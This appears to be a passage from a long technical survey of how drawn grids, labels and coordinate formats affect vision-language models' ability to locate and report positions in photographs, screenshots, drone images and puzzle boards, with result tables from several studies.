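Mark-Grid has the model answer with labels instead of coordinates, adds a second round, and enlarges the image for that round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result gives an idea of how much each change matters. The second round can succeed only if the crop from the first includes at least part of the target, so the model must have chosen a suitable area from the whole, unenlarged screenshot at least 95% of the time. Since it hits only 12% of targets when it answers with coordinates, it probably has trouble turning locations into coordinates.

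Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score on plain screenshots may be partly due to a coordinate mix-up, because Gemini models usually answer in normalized coordinates and the software may read these as pixels. Cell numbers rule out this mix-up. If it explains most of the low score, converting the coordinates correctly would have closed much of the gap without drawing anything on the screenshots.

Li and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the open models by recording which part of the screenshot received the most attention from the last word of the instruction. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, that point fell inside the target 27.59% of the time, compared with 7.94% for the coordinates the model wrote. The researchers chose this layer by experiment, which inflates the result, and the average over all layers was only 8.62%. The correct location was therefore available somewhere in the model more often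 than in its answers, but not reliably. Axis-Grid raised the accuracy of the written coordinates to 25.79%, close to that of the best layer.

Enlargement mattered more on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with professional software on screens that often exceed 4K resolution. Resizing can make small icons on such screens unrecognisable. A single round of overlays hardly helped. With Axis-Grid, GPT-4o rose from 1.27% to 1.96% and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.95% to 0.63%. Two rounds raised the scores to 12.52% and 47.80%. Cropping can restore the lost detail, and it also works without a grid. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) compares several predictions for the same click and, when they are uncertain, enlarges a region whose size depends on how widely they scatter. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by up to 13.4%.

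### A grid on a drone's camera

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Language Models for Semantic Navigation and Manipulation*, put a grid on images that a drone took from above to guide a four-legged robot on the ground. The robot had to move lettered cubes and arrange them into words. The overlay, GridMask, has its origin at the centre of the image and usually has cells 80 pixels on a side. For an image of width w and height h, the grid point (i, j) lies at pixel

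x = w/2 + 80i, y = h/2 − 80j

In an image of 640 × 480 pixels, a cube at pixel (480, 160) is at (2, 1) on the grid. The model reads this position, and the software converts it to metres using the camera's field of view and the drone's height, which the drone's other instruments measure. At a height of 2 metres with a field of view of 90°, the image covers 2 × 2 × tan 45° = 4 metres of ground from side to side. The image is eight cells wide, so each cell is half a metre across and the cube is 1 metre to the right of the point below the drone.

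Liu and colleagues found that the grid made models' position estimates more accurate both with and without fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. A model fine-tuned on 400 images with grids had a median error of about 0.15 cells, or 7.5 centimetres in the example above. Without fine-tuning or a grid, the average error was 1.89 cells.

A model fine-tuned on 200 images with grids did worse on plain images than one fine-tuned on 200 plain images. It had learned to rely on the grid, so if the drawing software failed, the robot would get less accurate positions than if its developers had never used a grid. The researchers suggest training on both kinds of image, or switching between two models depending on whether the image has a grid.

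For the real robots, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 images with grids. The median error in the ground robot's position was about 0.13 metres, including error from the drone's movement and lens. The robots completed 12 of 15 tasks. A grid can help a model locate a cube but not identify the letter on it, and the model named the cubes correctly only 74% of the time, often confusing similar letters such as L and T when a cube was rotated.

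### When the model already has a scale

Collins, Bolton and colleagues (2026) found in *SketchVLM* that the same grid can help one model and harm another. Their system lets a model draw on an image to explain its answer, and software can add a coordinate grid along the left and bottom edges. In one test, models had to connect numbered dots in 100 pictures, including puzzles from children's worksheets. For each picture, the researchers calculated the root-mean-square distance in pixels between the dots and the nearest points that the model drew. The table shows the median error over all the pictures, and separately over 21 pictures of randomly placed dots. Without the grid, the models gave coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1000.

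| Model | All pictures, no grid | All pictures, edge grid | Random dots, no grid | Random dots, edge grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 33.2 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.7 | 33.9 | 5.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 34.2 | 26.5 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.7 | 40.2 | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1 | 29.5 | 32.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 110.5 | 40.1 | 90.8 | 19.7 |

The grid cut GPT-5's error by almost two thirds but made Gemini 3 Pro's seven times larger. The grid lies at the edge of the picture, so it can't have increased Gemini's error by covering the dots.

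Collins and colleagues propose that the grid conflicts with the coordinates Gemini normally uses. They tested this by asking Gemini 3 Pro to answer on a scale of 0 to 2000 instead of its usual 0 to 1000. It mostly adapted, but some drawings, though the right shape, were compressed or shifted, as if the model had mixed the two scales.

They also suggest that a grid limits precision, because a model that reads positions from it tends to round them. The results for random dots fit this well. Without the grid, the six models' errors range from 2.4 to 90.8 pixels, but with it they all fall between 18 and 24. If a model rounds every position to the nearest line of a grid with spacing s, the error on each axis is equally likely to be anywhere from −s/2 to s/2. Its mean square is s²/12, and adding the two axes gives

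error = s/√6 ≈ 0.41s

A spacing of about 50 pixels would therefore produce an error of about 20 pixels, however well the model sees. That would make GPT-5 much more accurate but Gemini 3 Pro much less so. Rounding does not explain all of the error, because Gemini 3 Pro's error with the grid on a set of outline drawings was 65.1 pixels, the worst of the six models. The clash of scales probably also contributed.

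Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with screenshots point the same way. It gained only 10 points from Axis-Grid, whose scale is in pixels, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 51. The newer model also scored 50.8% when the dots carried row and column numbers, as in the original Scaffold prompting, but only 18.75% when they carried pixel coordinates. Pixel coordinates, unlike row numbers, can be mistaken for positions on the 0 to 1000 scale. This is only suggestive, because the two methods differ in other ways and the samples seem to be small. Frontera Del Valle likewise concludes that models share no readable coordinate system.

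Developers need to test a grid on each model they use and retest it when they change models. Labels that use the model's own coordinate scale should reduce the conflict, but rounding will still reduce precision.

The effect also depends on the kind of answer. When the task was only to name the container a falling ball would land in, the edge grid changed the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by less than 4 points in either direction. A test with answers in words may therefore fail to show that a drawing makes coordinates seven times less precise.

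### Hidden detail and extra calls

Lines across the image can cover what the model needs to find. On the kitchen photograph, the cells of a 30 × 30 grid would measure about 21 × 14 pixels, so nearly every encoder patch would contain a line. This may be why the densest grids gave Chae and colleagues their smallest gains over plain photographs. Spacing may matter too, since *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports that accuracy on coloured grids depends on how the cells line up with the encoder's patches. Developers can keep everything visible by putting the scale at the edges or, as Lei and colleagues did, by also sending the plain image, though a second image of the same size doubles the number of visual tokens.

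Mark-Grid's repeated rounds raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average time per click from 7.18 seconds on the plain screenshot to 27.00 seconds. This adds about ten minutes to a task with 30 clicks. The delay is more serious for a moving robot, because the scene may have changed by the time the second answer arrives.

An error in the first round also carries over into the second. If the crop misses the button, no cell in the new grid contains it, but the prompt still requires exactly four cell numbers and gives the model no way to report that the target is missing. The software will turn the answer into a click with no sign of an error, as with the box numbers that GPT-4V invented on web pages.

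## When the model sees the object but misreports its position

Mark-Grid's results with Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that a model can find a button on a screen and still fail to give its coordinates. In September 2026 Frontera Del Valle tested directly for this kind of readout error. He kept the images and task the same and changed only how the possible answers described each place.

### One question, three sets of options

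He took 200 photographs from COCO and chose one object in each, such as a microwave. The prompt listed nine positions, one for each cell of a three-by-three grid, and asked which one matched the object's location. The grid was not drawn on the photograph. The options were English names such as "middle-right" in one version, normalized coordinates in another and pixel coordinates in a third. Both coordinate versions included the location of (0, 0) and the direction of the axes, and the pixel version also included the image size. For each photograph, the options came in the same order every time, and the model always answered with a single digit.

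Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, chose the correct position in 68.5% of the photographs when the options were English names, 59.5% when they were normalized coordinates and 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates. Guessing would give 11.1%. The model never had to write a coordinate, so the drop in accuracy with coordinates must arise when it matches the place it has registered to one of the listed pairs. Accuracy was 44 to 53 percentage points higher with names than with pixel coordinates for small, medium and large objects. On a finer grid of 16 cells, the model was correct 26.0% of the time with names and 7.5% with pixel coordinates, which is close to the 6.25% expected from guessing.

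*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers separate evidence that models can register a position and then lose it. Researchers trained simple classifiers to recover the coordinates of objects in charts from the internal activity of three models. The classifiers were 100% accurate on activity from the vision encoder and less accurate on activity from the language model.

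Frontera Del Valle also reversed the question, giving Qwen3-VL-4B a position and asking which of six objects was there. The model was correct 96.0% of the time when the position was an English name and 92.5% when it was a pixel coordinate, a difference that could be chance. He concludes that coordinates lower accuracy when they are among the answers but barely affect it when they are in the question.

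The photographs are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. In his example, the six options are a fork, a kite, a bottle, a microwave, a baseball glove and a donut. If only the microwave is in the photograph, the model can answer without using the coordinate. Accuracy was still 93.5% when the coordinate was paired with the name of a different place. He ran the same test on simple drawings of four coloured squares, where the model had to pick out one of several visible objects. Putting a pixel coordinate in the question lowered accuracy by 20 points there, compared with 28 points when the coordinates were in the answers.

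### How the scale decides which model wins

The table shows the percentage of correct choices for five models on the same 200 photographs.

| Model | English names | Normalized coordinates | Pixel coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 5.0 | 59.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0 | 19.0 | 13.5 |
| Gemini (Flash) | 94.5 | 94.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 22.0 | 34.0 |

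The two Qwen models score the same when they give positions as English names. With pixel coordinates the older Qwen2.5-VL leads by 39 points, and with normalized coordinates the newer Qwen3-VL leads by more than 54. The lead reverses because each model does better on the scale it was trained on. Qwen2.5-VL learned to give positions in pixels, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a switch to a normalized scale of 0 to 1000. A benchmark that uses only one scale would therefore show a large gap between the models and perhaps rank them wrongly.

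Gemini lost almost nothing with normalized coordinates, the scale Gemini models usually use, but it lost 15.5 points with pixel coordinates, or 11.1 points excluding unusable answers. GPT-4o lost only 5 points with pixel coordinates, which could be chance. Its score also had less room to fall because it was weak at the task even with English names.

### Reading one unit as the other

Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.0% with normalized coordinates, well below the 11.1% expected from guessing, so its errors must have been systematic. Frontera Del Valle attributes them to the model treating the normalized numbers as pixels.

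Take an image of 640 × 426 pixels with a microwave in the middle-right cell. The centre of that cell is (533, 213) in pixels and (833, 500) in normalized coordinates, so (833, 500) is the right option. A model that reads the options as pixels will look for the pair closest to (533, 213). The pair (833, 500) now seems to lie outside the image, about 415 pixels away. The closest is (500, 167), at a distance of

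√((533 − 500)² + (213 − 167)²) ≈ 57 pixels

On the normalized scale, however, (500, 167) is in the top-centre cell. The model has located the microwave correctly but chosen the wrong answer. In an image of this size, the same misreading gives the wrong option for an object at the centre of any cell except the top-left.

Qwen2.5-VL chose the option that this misreading predicts in 53.0% of the photographs, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Qwen3-VL made the opposite mistake, but less often. When the options were in pixels, it chose the one that a normalized reading predicts 28.0% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. For the microwave, that option is (533, 355), the bottom-right cell. InternVL3, Gemini and GPT-4o showed neither pattern, so their losses need another explanation. Frontera Del Valle devised this test only after ten other explanations had failed, which makes a lucky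 match more likely, but 53% is too far above 12% for luck to be plausible.

Models can also differ in the order of the two coordinates. *LookAnything* (2026), which compares many models on following people's gaze, had to swap the axes in Gemini's answers because Gemini gives the vertical coordinate first. In that order, the middle-right cell is (500, 833). A program that reads the horizontal coordinate first will place this point in the bottom-centre cell.

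### Does the model read the coordinate at all?

One apparent remedy is to print each position's English name beside its pixel coordinates, as in "(533, 213) [middle-right]". This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 20.0% to 39.0%. The names might have helped the model interpret the coordinates, or the model might have used the names instead.

The mispaired-label test, in which every coordinate carries the name of a different cell, separates the two. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right coordinate 16.0% of the time, the right name 25.0% and neither 59.0%. Dividing the share that follows the coordinate by chance gives the readership of each system:

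ρ (pixels) = 0.160 / (1/9) = 1.44

ρ (normalized) = 0.450 / (1/9) = 4.05

Qwen3-VL-4B therefore follows normalized coordinates four times as often as chance, even when a name contradicts them, but makes little use of pixel coordinates. The improvement to 39.0% probably came mostly from the names. That score is far below the 68.5% for names alone, so the coordinates seem to have hurt performance.

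A version with colours gave a more extreme result. Six options described colours by their angle on a colour wheel, each with the wrong colour word attached. The model followed the word 75.1% of the time and the angle 5.1%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

On pixel coordinates, readership was 1.12 for InternVL3-2B, 1.89 for GPT-4o, 4.86 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6.62 for Gemini. The two models with the lowest values, InternVL3-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, also lost most of their accuracy when pixels replaced names. This suggested that readership might predict accuracy, so Frontera Del Valle registered a prediction before trying two more ways of describing the cells. Grid references from A1 to C3 had a readership of 1.26, and percentages of the image's width and height had 1.30. Both values were below the 1.44 for pixels, so he predicted accuracies below 20.0%. Accuracy was higher than predicted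 for both, at 31.0% for grid references and 23.0% for percentages, and grid references had the higher accuracy despite their lower readership.

He attributes the failure to the competing names, which conflicted most with the grid references. Readership can therefore show that a model reads a coordinate system, but not how well it will perform with that system.

### When models write their own coordinates

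Frontera Del Valle's results on real images come from one collection of photographs, many of them of people, and from coarse grids with a list of options. They do not cover tasks where a model has to produce a point or a box itself. Experiments on such tasks have found the same kind of error, but it explains only part of the failures.

The clearest case is Gemini 4 on architectural drawings. Shi and colleagues asked it to mark every copy of a symbol and give the positions in pixels. They counted 27% of the symbols as found when they read all its answers as pixels, and 38% when they read them all as normalized coordinates. Reading an answer as pixels whenever it contained a number above 1000 raised the figure to 53%. They then rewrote the prompt's two sentences about coordinates to ask for a scale of 0 to 1000, and Gemini 4 found 85% on the same drawings, with nothing added to them.

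*XRF-to-Optical Field-of-View Localization with Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on finding which part of an optical image an X-ray scan covered. Normalized coordinates raised the average intersection over union from 0.07 to 0.19 for GPT-5 and from 0.06 to 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.8. The test used only nine image pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

*Think Before You Locate* (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models to draw boxes on medical images without specifying a scale, then scored the same answers twice. The 9-billion-parameter model's average intersection over union was 1.04 out of 100 with its numbers read as pixels and 13.05 with them read as normalized coordinates. A model trained for the task scored 72.55, so the wrong unit hid some of the 9-billion-parameter model's ability but explained only a small part of the gap.

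A model that draws its answer on the image does not have to give coordinates. *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used 470 spatial problems to compare models that answer in text with image generators that mark the answer on the picture. GPT Image 2 solved 71 of the 192 problems that GPT-5.4 got wrong in text, but failed on 96 that GPT-5.4 got right. This comparison changed the model as well as the answer format. Among the image generators' failures, 88% were readable drawings of a wrong answer, which suggests that an easier way to answer does not help much if the model has not worked out the answer.

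The scoring program can also cause readout errors. Frontera Del Valle found five cases where his own software had rated a capable model as poor. In one case, the model answered "Green" with a capital letter and a leading space, while the program looked for "green". In another, the program limited answers to eight tokens, and the model used them all on reasoning before it reached the answer. He found each error by reading the raw answers, because the scores alone looked like those of a weak model.

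### Clicks on a resized screenshot

Agents that operate a computer face the same problem when a screenshot and the screen have different sizes. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls this mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. For the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's servers shrink any image longer than 1,568 pixels on one side or containing more than 1.15 million pixels. A full-HD screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels exceeds both limits. The model then works from the smaller picture, but the developer's program needs coordinates for the original.

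Anthropic advises developers to shrink the screenshot themselves, for example to 1,280 × 720 pixels, and to scale the answer back:

x on screen = x in answer × (screen width / screenshot width)

The same rule applies to the height. Suppose the centre of a button is at (1500, 900) on the full-HD screen, and the model correctly reports its position on the smaller screenshot as (1000, 600). Multiplying both numbers by 1.5 gives the correct position on the full-HD screen. A program that skips this step will click 500 pixels too far left and 300 pixels too high. The error is always a third of the target's distance from the top-left corner, so clicks near that corner may still work and the fault may go unnoticed.

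Developers using the 4.6 models also had to declare the size of the display, and a wrong size shifted every click. The newer version described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* rejects a declared size and always uses the pixels of the screenshot it receives. A program that shrinks its screenshots must still convert the model's coordinates to match the full-size screen.

Zooming adds another conversion, from the enlarged crop back to the whole image. When Shi and colleagues let models choose where to zoom, Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL counted symbols as accurately as they did on crops that software had prepared. But only 64% of Gemini's positions and 21% of Qwen's were close enough to a symbol, compared with 95% and 70% when software cut the crops and converted the positions. Software does this simple arithmetic reliably, so developers have little reason to leave it to the model.

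### Better sight or an easier answer

An overlay usually changes both the picture and the answer format, so the score on the plain image with coordinates is a poor baseline for judging the overlay's gains. GPT-4V's 25.7% with box coordinates, for example, doesn't show how often it found the object. If a drawn grid raised Qwen3-VL-4B from 20% to 65% on Frontera Del Valle's photographs, the gain wouldn't be good evidence that the model saw much better, because it already gets 68.5% on the plain photographs with English names. Grid references give 31% even with no grid on the picture.

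A fair comparison would therefore also test the unmarked image, once with answers in plain words and once with coordinates on the model's own scale. If either matches the overlay's score, the drawing has probably only made the answer easier to express. That can still be useful, but a change to the prompt or a line of conversion code may work as well without covering any of the image. It would also avoid conflicts such as the one between SketchVLM's edge grid and Gemini 3 Pro's usual coordinates. However, nine named cells test only rough position, so they cannot show whether an overlay that makes a robot's grip more precise has improved the model's perception of the position or its reporting of it.

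Grids may have little error left to correct in some newer models. Anthropic found no reliable gain from drawing coordinate grids on screenshots. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) found that overlays did not make current models' coordinates more accurate on synthetic counting scenes, where the average offset was already about 1% of the permitted error.

Readout errors also appeared in the same scenes as wrong totals. GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes in one picture with correct types and positions, then gave totals that added up to 188. Across 50 pictures, it produced 20 perfect lists and gave wrong totals with 19 of them. Counting the list entries with software instead of using the models' stated totals reduced the errors of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 71% to 84%, with no change to the images or the models' answers.

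## Adding labels step by step to a puzzle board

In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) added labels to puzzle boards in stages to find out which parts of an overlay help. The puzzles come from *SPaRC* (Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, 2025), a collection based on the video game *The Witness*.

In each puzzle, the model must draw one continuous path along the lines of a grid, from a start (a large circle) to an exit (a short stub at the edge). The path cannot visit the same point twice, and it must satisfy the symbols in the cells it goes around. For example, it must separate squares of different colours and run along exactly two sides of a cell that contains two triangles. The model writes the path as a list of coordinates. Cells and the lines between them share one coordinate system, so a board of 3 × 3 cells has 7 × 7 positions. Cells have two odd coordinates,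 and the path must stay off them. A path through (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 2) separates the top-left cell, (1, 1), from the rest of the board.

People solved 98 of 100 puzzles. In 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini solved 12.6% when it received the board as text and 5.6% when it received a screenshot.

### Six versions of the same board

The 2026 experiments used 500 test puzzles and seven open models with 24 to 397 billion parameters. The first overlay marks the start with an S and the exit with an E. The second draws grid lines and numbers the columns and rows in a margin, and the third combines the two. The fourth adds the coordinates of every position, such as (1, 3), on the board itself. The last also replaces the pictures of symbols with words such as "star". The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each model solved.

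| Model | Plain board | S and E | Axis numbers | Both | All coordinates | Words for symbols | Text only, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 14.4 | 32.6 | 16.8 | 45.8 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8.2 | 23.0 | 12.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.2 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 16.6 |
| GLM 4.6V | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
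| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The largest model gained 34 points in total. The letters S and E alone added 18.2 points and axis numbers alone added 2.4, but the letters and numbers together added 31.4. This makes sense because a model fails if it either starts in the wrong place or miscounts the columns. The last two stages added another 2.6 points, which could be chance. Replacing pictures with words slightly lowered the scores of three models, so recognising a star or a triangle was probably not the main difficulty once the coordinates were on the board.

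Gemma 3 and Mistral did not measurably improve with any overlay. They also solved fewer than 2% of the puzzles from text, so they probably lacked the planning ability needed to benefit from better labels.

The four strongest models scored 4.4 to 10.4 points higher with their best labelled image than with text alone. An image keeps the two-dimensional layout, which text breaks into rows. However, a better prompt can raise the text scores. In 2025, a prompt that stated the path rules more explicitly raised o4-mini's score on text from 15.8% to 21.0%.

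### Where the errors moved

Kaesberg and colleagues also checked whether each path was legal, meaning it had the right start and exit, made no jumps, visited no point twice and stayed off the cells. Averaged over the seven models, only 11.8% of paths on plain boards had the right start and exit, compared with about 90% with all coordinates or with words. The share of paths without jumps rose only from 68.2% to 76.3%. Between 60% and 68% of paths stayed off the cells in every image version, with no clear trend as labels were added. The share of legal paths rose from 8.9% to about 48%.

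A legal path can still break the rules that the symbols set. The models solved an average of 3.7% of puzzles on plain boards and 18.0% on boards with words. Dividing by the share of legal paths gives

plain boards: 3.7 / 8.9 ≈ 0.41

boards with words: 18.0 / 48 ≈ 0.37

The labels produced five times as many legal paths, but with or without them, about four in ten legal paths satisfied the symbols and solved the puzzle. This comparison is rough because the few legal paths on plain boards probably came from easier puzzles. Even with words, accuracy fell sharply on the two hardest of the five difficulty levels.

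### Counting from the wrong column

The axis numbers come with grid lines and a margin, either of which might affect the score, so the researchers tested them separately on the three strongest models. Grid lines alone raised Qwen 3.5 397B's score from 14.4% to 15.8%. Adding a blank margin cut it to 4.4%, and printing the numbers in that margin raised it to 16.8%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

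The blank margin seems to have shifted the models' counting. With a blank margin, 17% to 46% of the reported starts and exits were one step off, compared with 4% to 5% when the margin contained numbers. If a model treats the empty strip as column 0, it will report a start at (0, 4) as (1, 4). An overlay can therefore cause models to misplace things without covering any of the board, by changing what looks like its edge.

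Counting errors also explain much of what Zhang and colleagues found on their puzzle boards, where border numbers made Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking far more accurate at giving a cell's row and column. Without the numbers, its accuracy fell from 40.4% on boards of 6 × 6 cells to 8.8% on boards of 12 × 12, and almost half of its wrong answers were one cell away from the target. The newer GPT-6.1 located 89.7% of cells on ordinary boards without border numbers and 97.9% with them. On mazes in flat colours without grid lines, it located only 43.3% without border numbers and 88.8% with them.

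### Recognising the symbols

In a separate test, models had to write out the whole board as a table of symbol codes without solving it. On plain boards, Qwen 3.5 397B identified 69% of starts, 48% of exits and 21% of gaps, which are breaks in the grid lines that the path cannot cross. It mistook most gaps for ordinary stretches of line. With words on the board, it identified every start, exit and gap.

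Labels did not always help the models recognise symbols. Qwen 3.5 27B recognised fewer symbols with axis numbers than on the plain board, and Qwen 3.5 397B did worse with axis numbers, S and E combined. The researchers suggest that the labels may have added clutter. Yet the 397B model solved three times as many puzzles with that same combination. Better symbol recognition can't explain that gain, which more likely came from having the start and exit marked and from easier counting.

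Across models and overlays, the correlation between recognition and puzzle solving depends heavily on how one measures recognition. It is 0.96 for the share of boards with every symbol right, but 0.51 for average accuracy per symbol. A high average can conceal many spoiled boards. If a model reads each of n positions correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, then

P(whole board correct) = aⁿ

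On a board with 49 positions, a model that is 98% accurate per position gets the whole board right 37% of the time, and one that is 95% accurate does so only 8% of the time. Since one missed gap can ruin a path, the stricter measure is arguably more relevant. But writing out a whole board and solving a puzzle both require a long answer without mistakes, which stronger models produce more often. The 0.96 may partly reflect this, and Kaesberg and colleagues caution that it does not prove that recognition alone determines success.

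They also tried faded, low-resolution and rotated boards. With all coordinates printed, fading and low resolution changed the scores of Qwen 3.5 397B and Gemma 4 by less than 4 points. This is weak evidence that labels compensate for a poor image, because the same damage had little effect on unlabelled boards either. Rotation did more harm, lowering Qwen's puzzle score by 9 points and the share of labelled boards it wrote out correctly by 33 points. The printed coordinates no longer ran in the usual reading order, so they may have distracted the model.

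### Training with and without labels

The researchers trained two smaller models, Qwen 3 VL 4B and 8B, on 500 other puzzles using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each puzzle several times and its better attempts become more likely. Training made little difference on plain boards, where the 4B model went from 1.4% to 0.8% and the 8B model from 0.2% to 0.4%. On boards with words, the 4B model improved from 1.4% to 5.2% and the 8B model from 1.2% to 5.8%. Both also gained about 3 percentage points on the text version, though these gains could be due to chance.

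The 4B model started at 1.4% on both kinds of image, so a lower starting score on plain boards doesn't explain why it learned only from labelled ones. The labels may have helped because the models earned rewards for legal paths, which were probably more common on labelled boards and gave the model more successes to learn from. The researchers tested each model only on the version it had trained on, so it's unclear whether training with labels would have helped on plain boards.

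Zhang and colleagues trained only the encoder and connector of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to read plain boards. When the model saw the board again after every few moves, training raised its success at Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, from 5.8% to 20.4%. Border numbers raised it to 18.7% without any training. The share of mazes the model solved in one attempt rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, although it had not trained on mazes, while border numbers raised that share to 38.7%. Because the language model had not changed, these gains must have come from better information about the board.

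The same training did not help a related model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. It learned to locate every cell correctly, but it still predicted the result of a single move no better than chance and solved 0.4% of the Sokoban levels. Unlike the first model, which was limited by poor perception, it could not apply the rules to a board.

### Do the gains show a perception bottleneck?

Kaesberg and colleagues acknowledge that their gains on SPaRC are "partly by construction", and they do not conclude that the models could plan all along and merely failed to see the board. Their software took labels such as S and E from the puzzle's data file, so the labels give the model part of the answer. Printed coordinates give it more, because they are the numbers that the model has to write in its answer.

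The other difficulty is that "perception" covers several steps. *Grid2Matrix* tested models on copying coloured grids into tables of numbers. Neither InternVL3.5-8B nor Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct copied any 9 × 9 grid without error. On 12 × 12 grids with three colours, Qwen got 35% of the cells right, compared with 33% for guessing. But simple classifiers trained on the output of the same models' encoders recovered every cell of grids as large as 32 × 32. The encoders had captured the layout, so labels on a board may help only with a later step, such as the readout.

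A fairer test would use only information that the model can get from the image. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, using puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few example images. The model first described each image separately, then solved the puzzle using those descriptions. It did significantly better than when it did everything in one step. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to misperceived images. This supports a perception bottleneck more directly than the SPaRC labels do, since no outside program supplied the contents of the image. It also suggests that the models could often see what they had missed when describing the image was their only task.

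### Reading characters and seeing squares

Most of the SPaRC labels are text, so models may have used reading to make up for a visual weakness. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) directly compared reading with seeing. He made 15 grids of 15 × 15 cells, with 11% to 42% of the cells filled, and drew each grid in two ways. One image showed a # for each filled cell and a dot for each empty one. The other showed black squares on white, with no grid lines. Both were image files, and three models had to transcribe them without using code.

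The table gives the share of cells each model got right and its F1 score for filled cells. F1 combines precision (the share of cells reported as filled that were filled) and recall (the share of filled cells that the model found).

| Model | Characters: cells right | Characters: F1 | Squares: cells right | Squares: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6% | 83.4% | 66.9% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.3% | 84.0% | 65.9% | 39.2% |
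| Gemini 3 Thinking | 83.9% | 62.8% | 73.3% | 28.7% |

The results for squares are worse than they look, because all three models were close to guessing. About 60 of the 225 cells in an average grid were filled, so a model that called every cell empty would get 73% of the cells right, and one that filled 60 cells at random would get an F1 of about 27%. Claude reported too few filled cells, ChatGPT reported too many on dense grids, and Gemini filled the denser grids with a repeated L shape that was not in the image.

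Adjacent black squares merge into larger shapes, which might make them harder to count, but adding grid lines raised Claude's F1 only to 32.6%. Printing a 1 in each black square and a 0 in each white one had a much larger effect. On three of the grids, Claude's F1 rose from about 35% to 79.6% and Gemini's from about 29% to 85.7%. ChatGPT reached 51.1%, which would be a modest gain over the 39% or so that Levental's table gives for plain squares, although he describes the effect of the digits as harmful. He ran each condition only once, through the companies' websites, so the smaller differences are unreliable, but the gap between characters and squares is large and appears in all three models.

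These digits also give the model the answer, because a model that reads a 1 no longer has to judge whether the square is black. The improvement therefore shows that the model can read characters in their places, but it is little evidence of how well the model sees squares. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which models matched shapes, faces and parts of objects much better when they could name what they saw. Learning made-up names for unfamiliar things also helped. But training on the task itself generalised even better, without relying on names, so the weakness does not seem permanent.

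### Labels on a game screen

Every label on a SPaRC board is correct, but hobbyists who had models play the video game Pokémon Red in 2025 worked with less reliable ones. In *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous hobbyist gave Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 screenshots with grid coordinates printed on them. The models could also add their own labels to places on the map, such as a door and where it led, and the software printed these on later screenshots.

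The author saw "immediate but marginal benefits". Claude, for instance, no longer lost track of a building it had already found. But the models sometimes labelled a random patch of ground as an entrance, a mistake that could mislead them for hundreds of actions. Even with clear coordinates, none of the three models could plan a route much more complicated than a straight line.

Another overlay coloured passable tiles cyan and impassable ones red. The author thought the models needed it to play even vaguely competently, but they still tried to walk through red tiles. Blue boxes marking places a model had already visited had little effect until the prompt told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search", a standard method for exploring a maze. Claude then made a credible attempt at a forest maze, but gave up just before the exit.

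Claude completed the game in May 2026 with Opus 4.7. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), the two previous versions got stuck in a cave where the player must push boulders onto switches, because they could not see the switches. Opus 4.7 could see them, even without a new tool for enlarging parts of the screen. One commenter disagrees about the cause, recalling that Opus 4.6 noticed the switches but dismissed them as decoration. The software around the model had also changed, and nobody had run the older versions with it, so we can't tell from these accounts how much of the success came from better vision.

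## What lines, symbols and marks change inside the model

Suppose a model receives a picture of a red circle and a blue square and reports a blue circle and a red square. It has registered both colours and both shapes but paired them wrongly. Psychologists call such wrong pairings illusory conjunctions, and the task of keeping each feature with its object the binding problem. The problem grows quickly with the number of objects. If n objects all differ in colour and in shape, separate lists of the colours and shapes allow n! pairings, which is 2 for two objects, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten.

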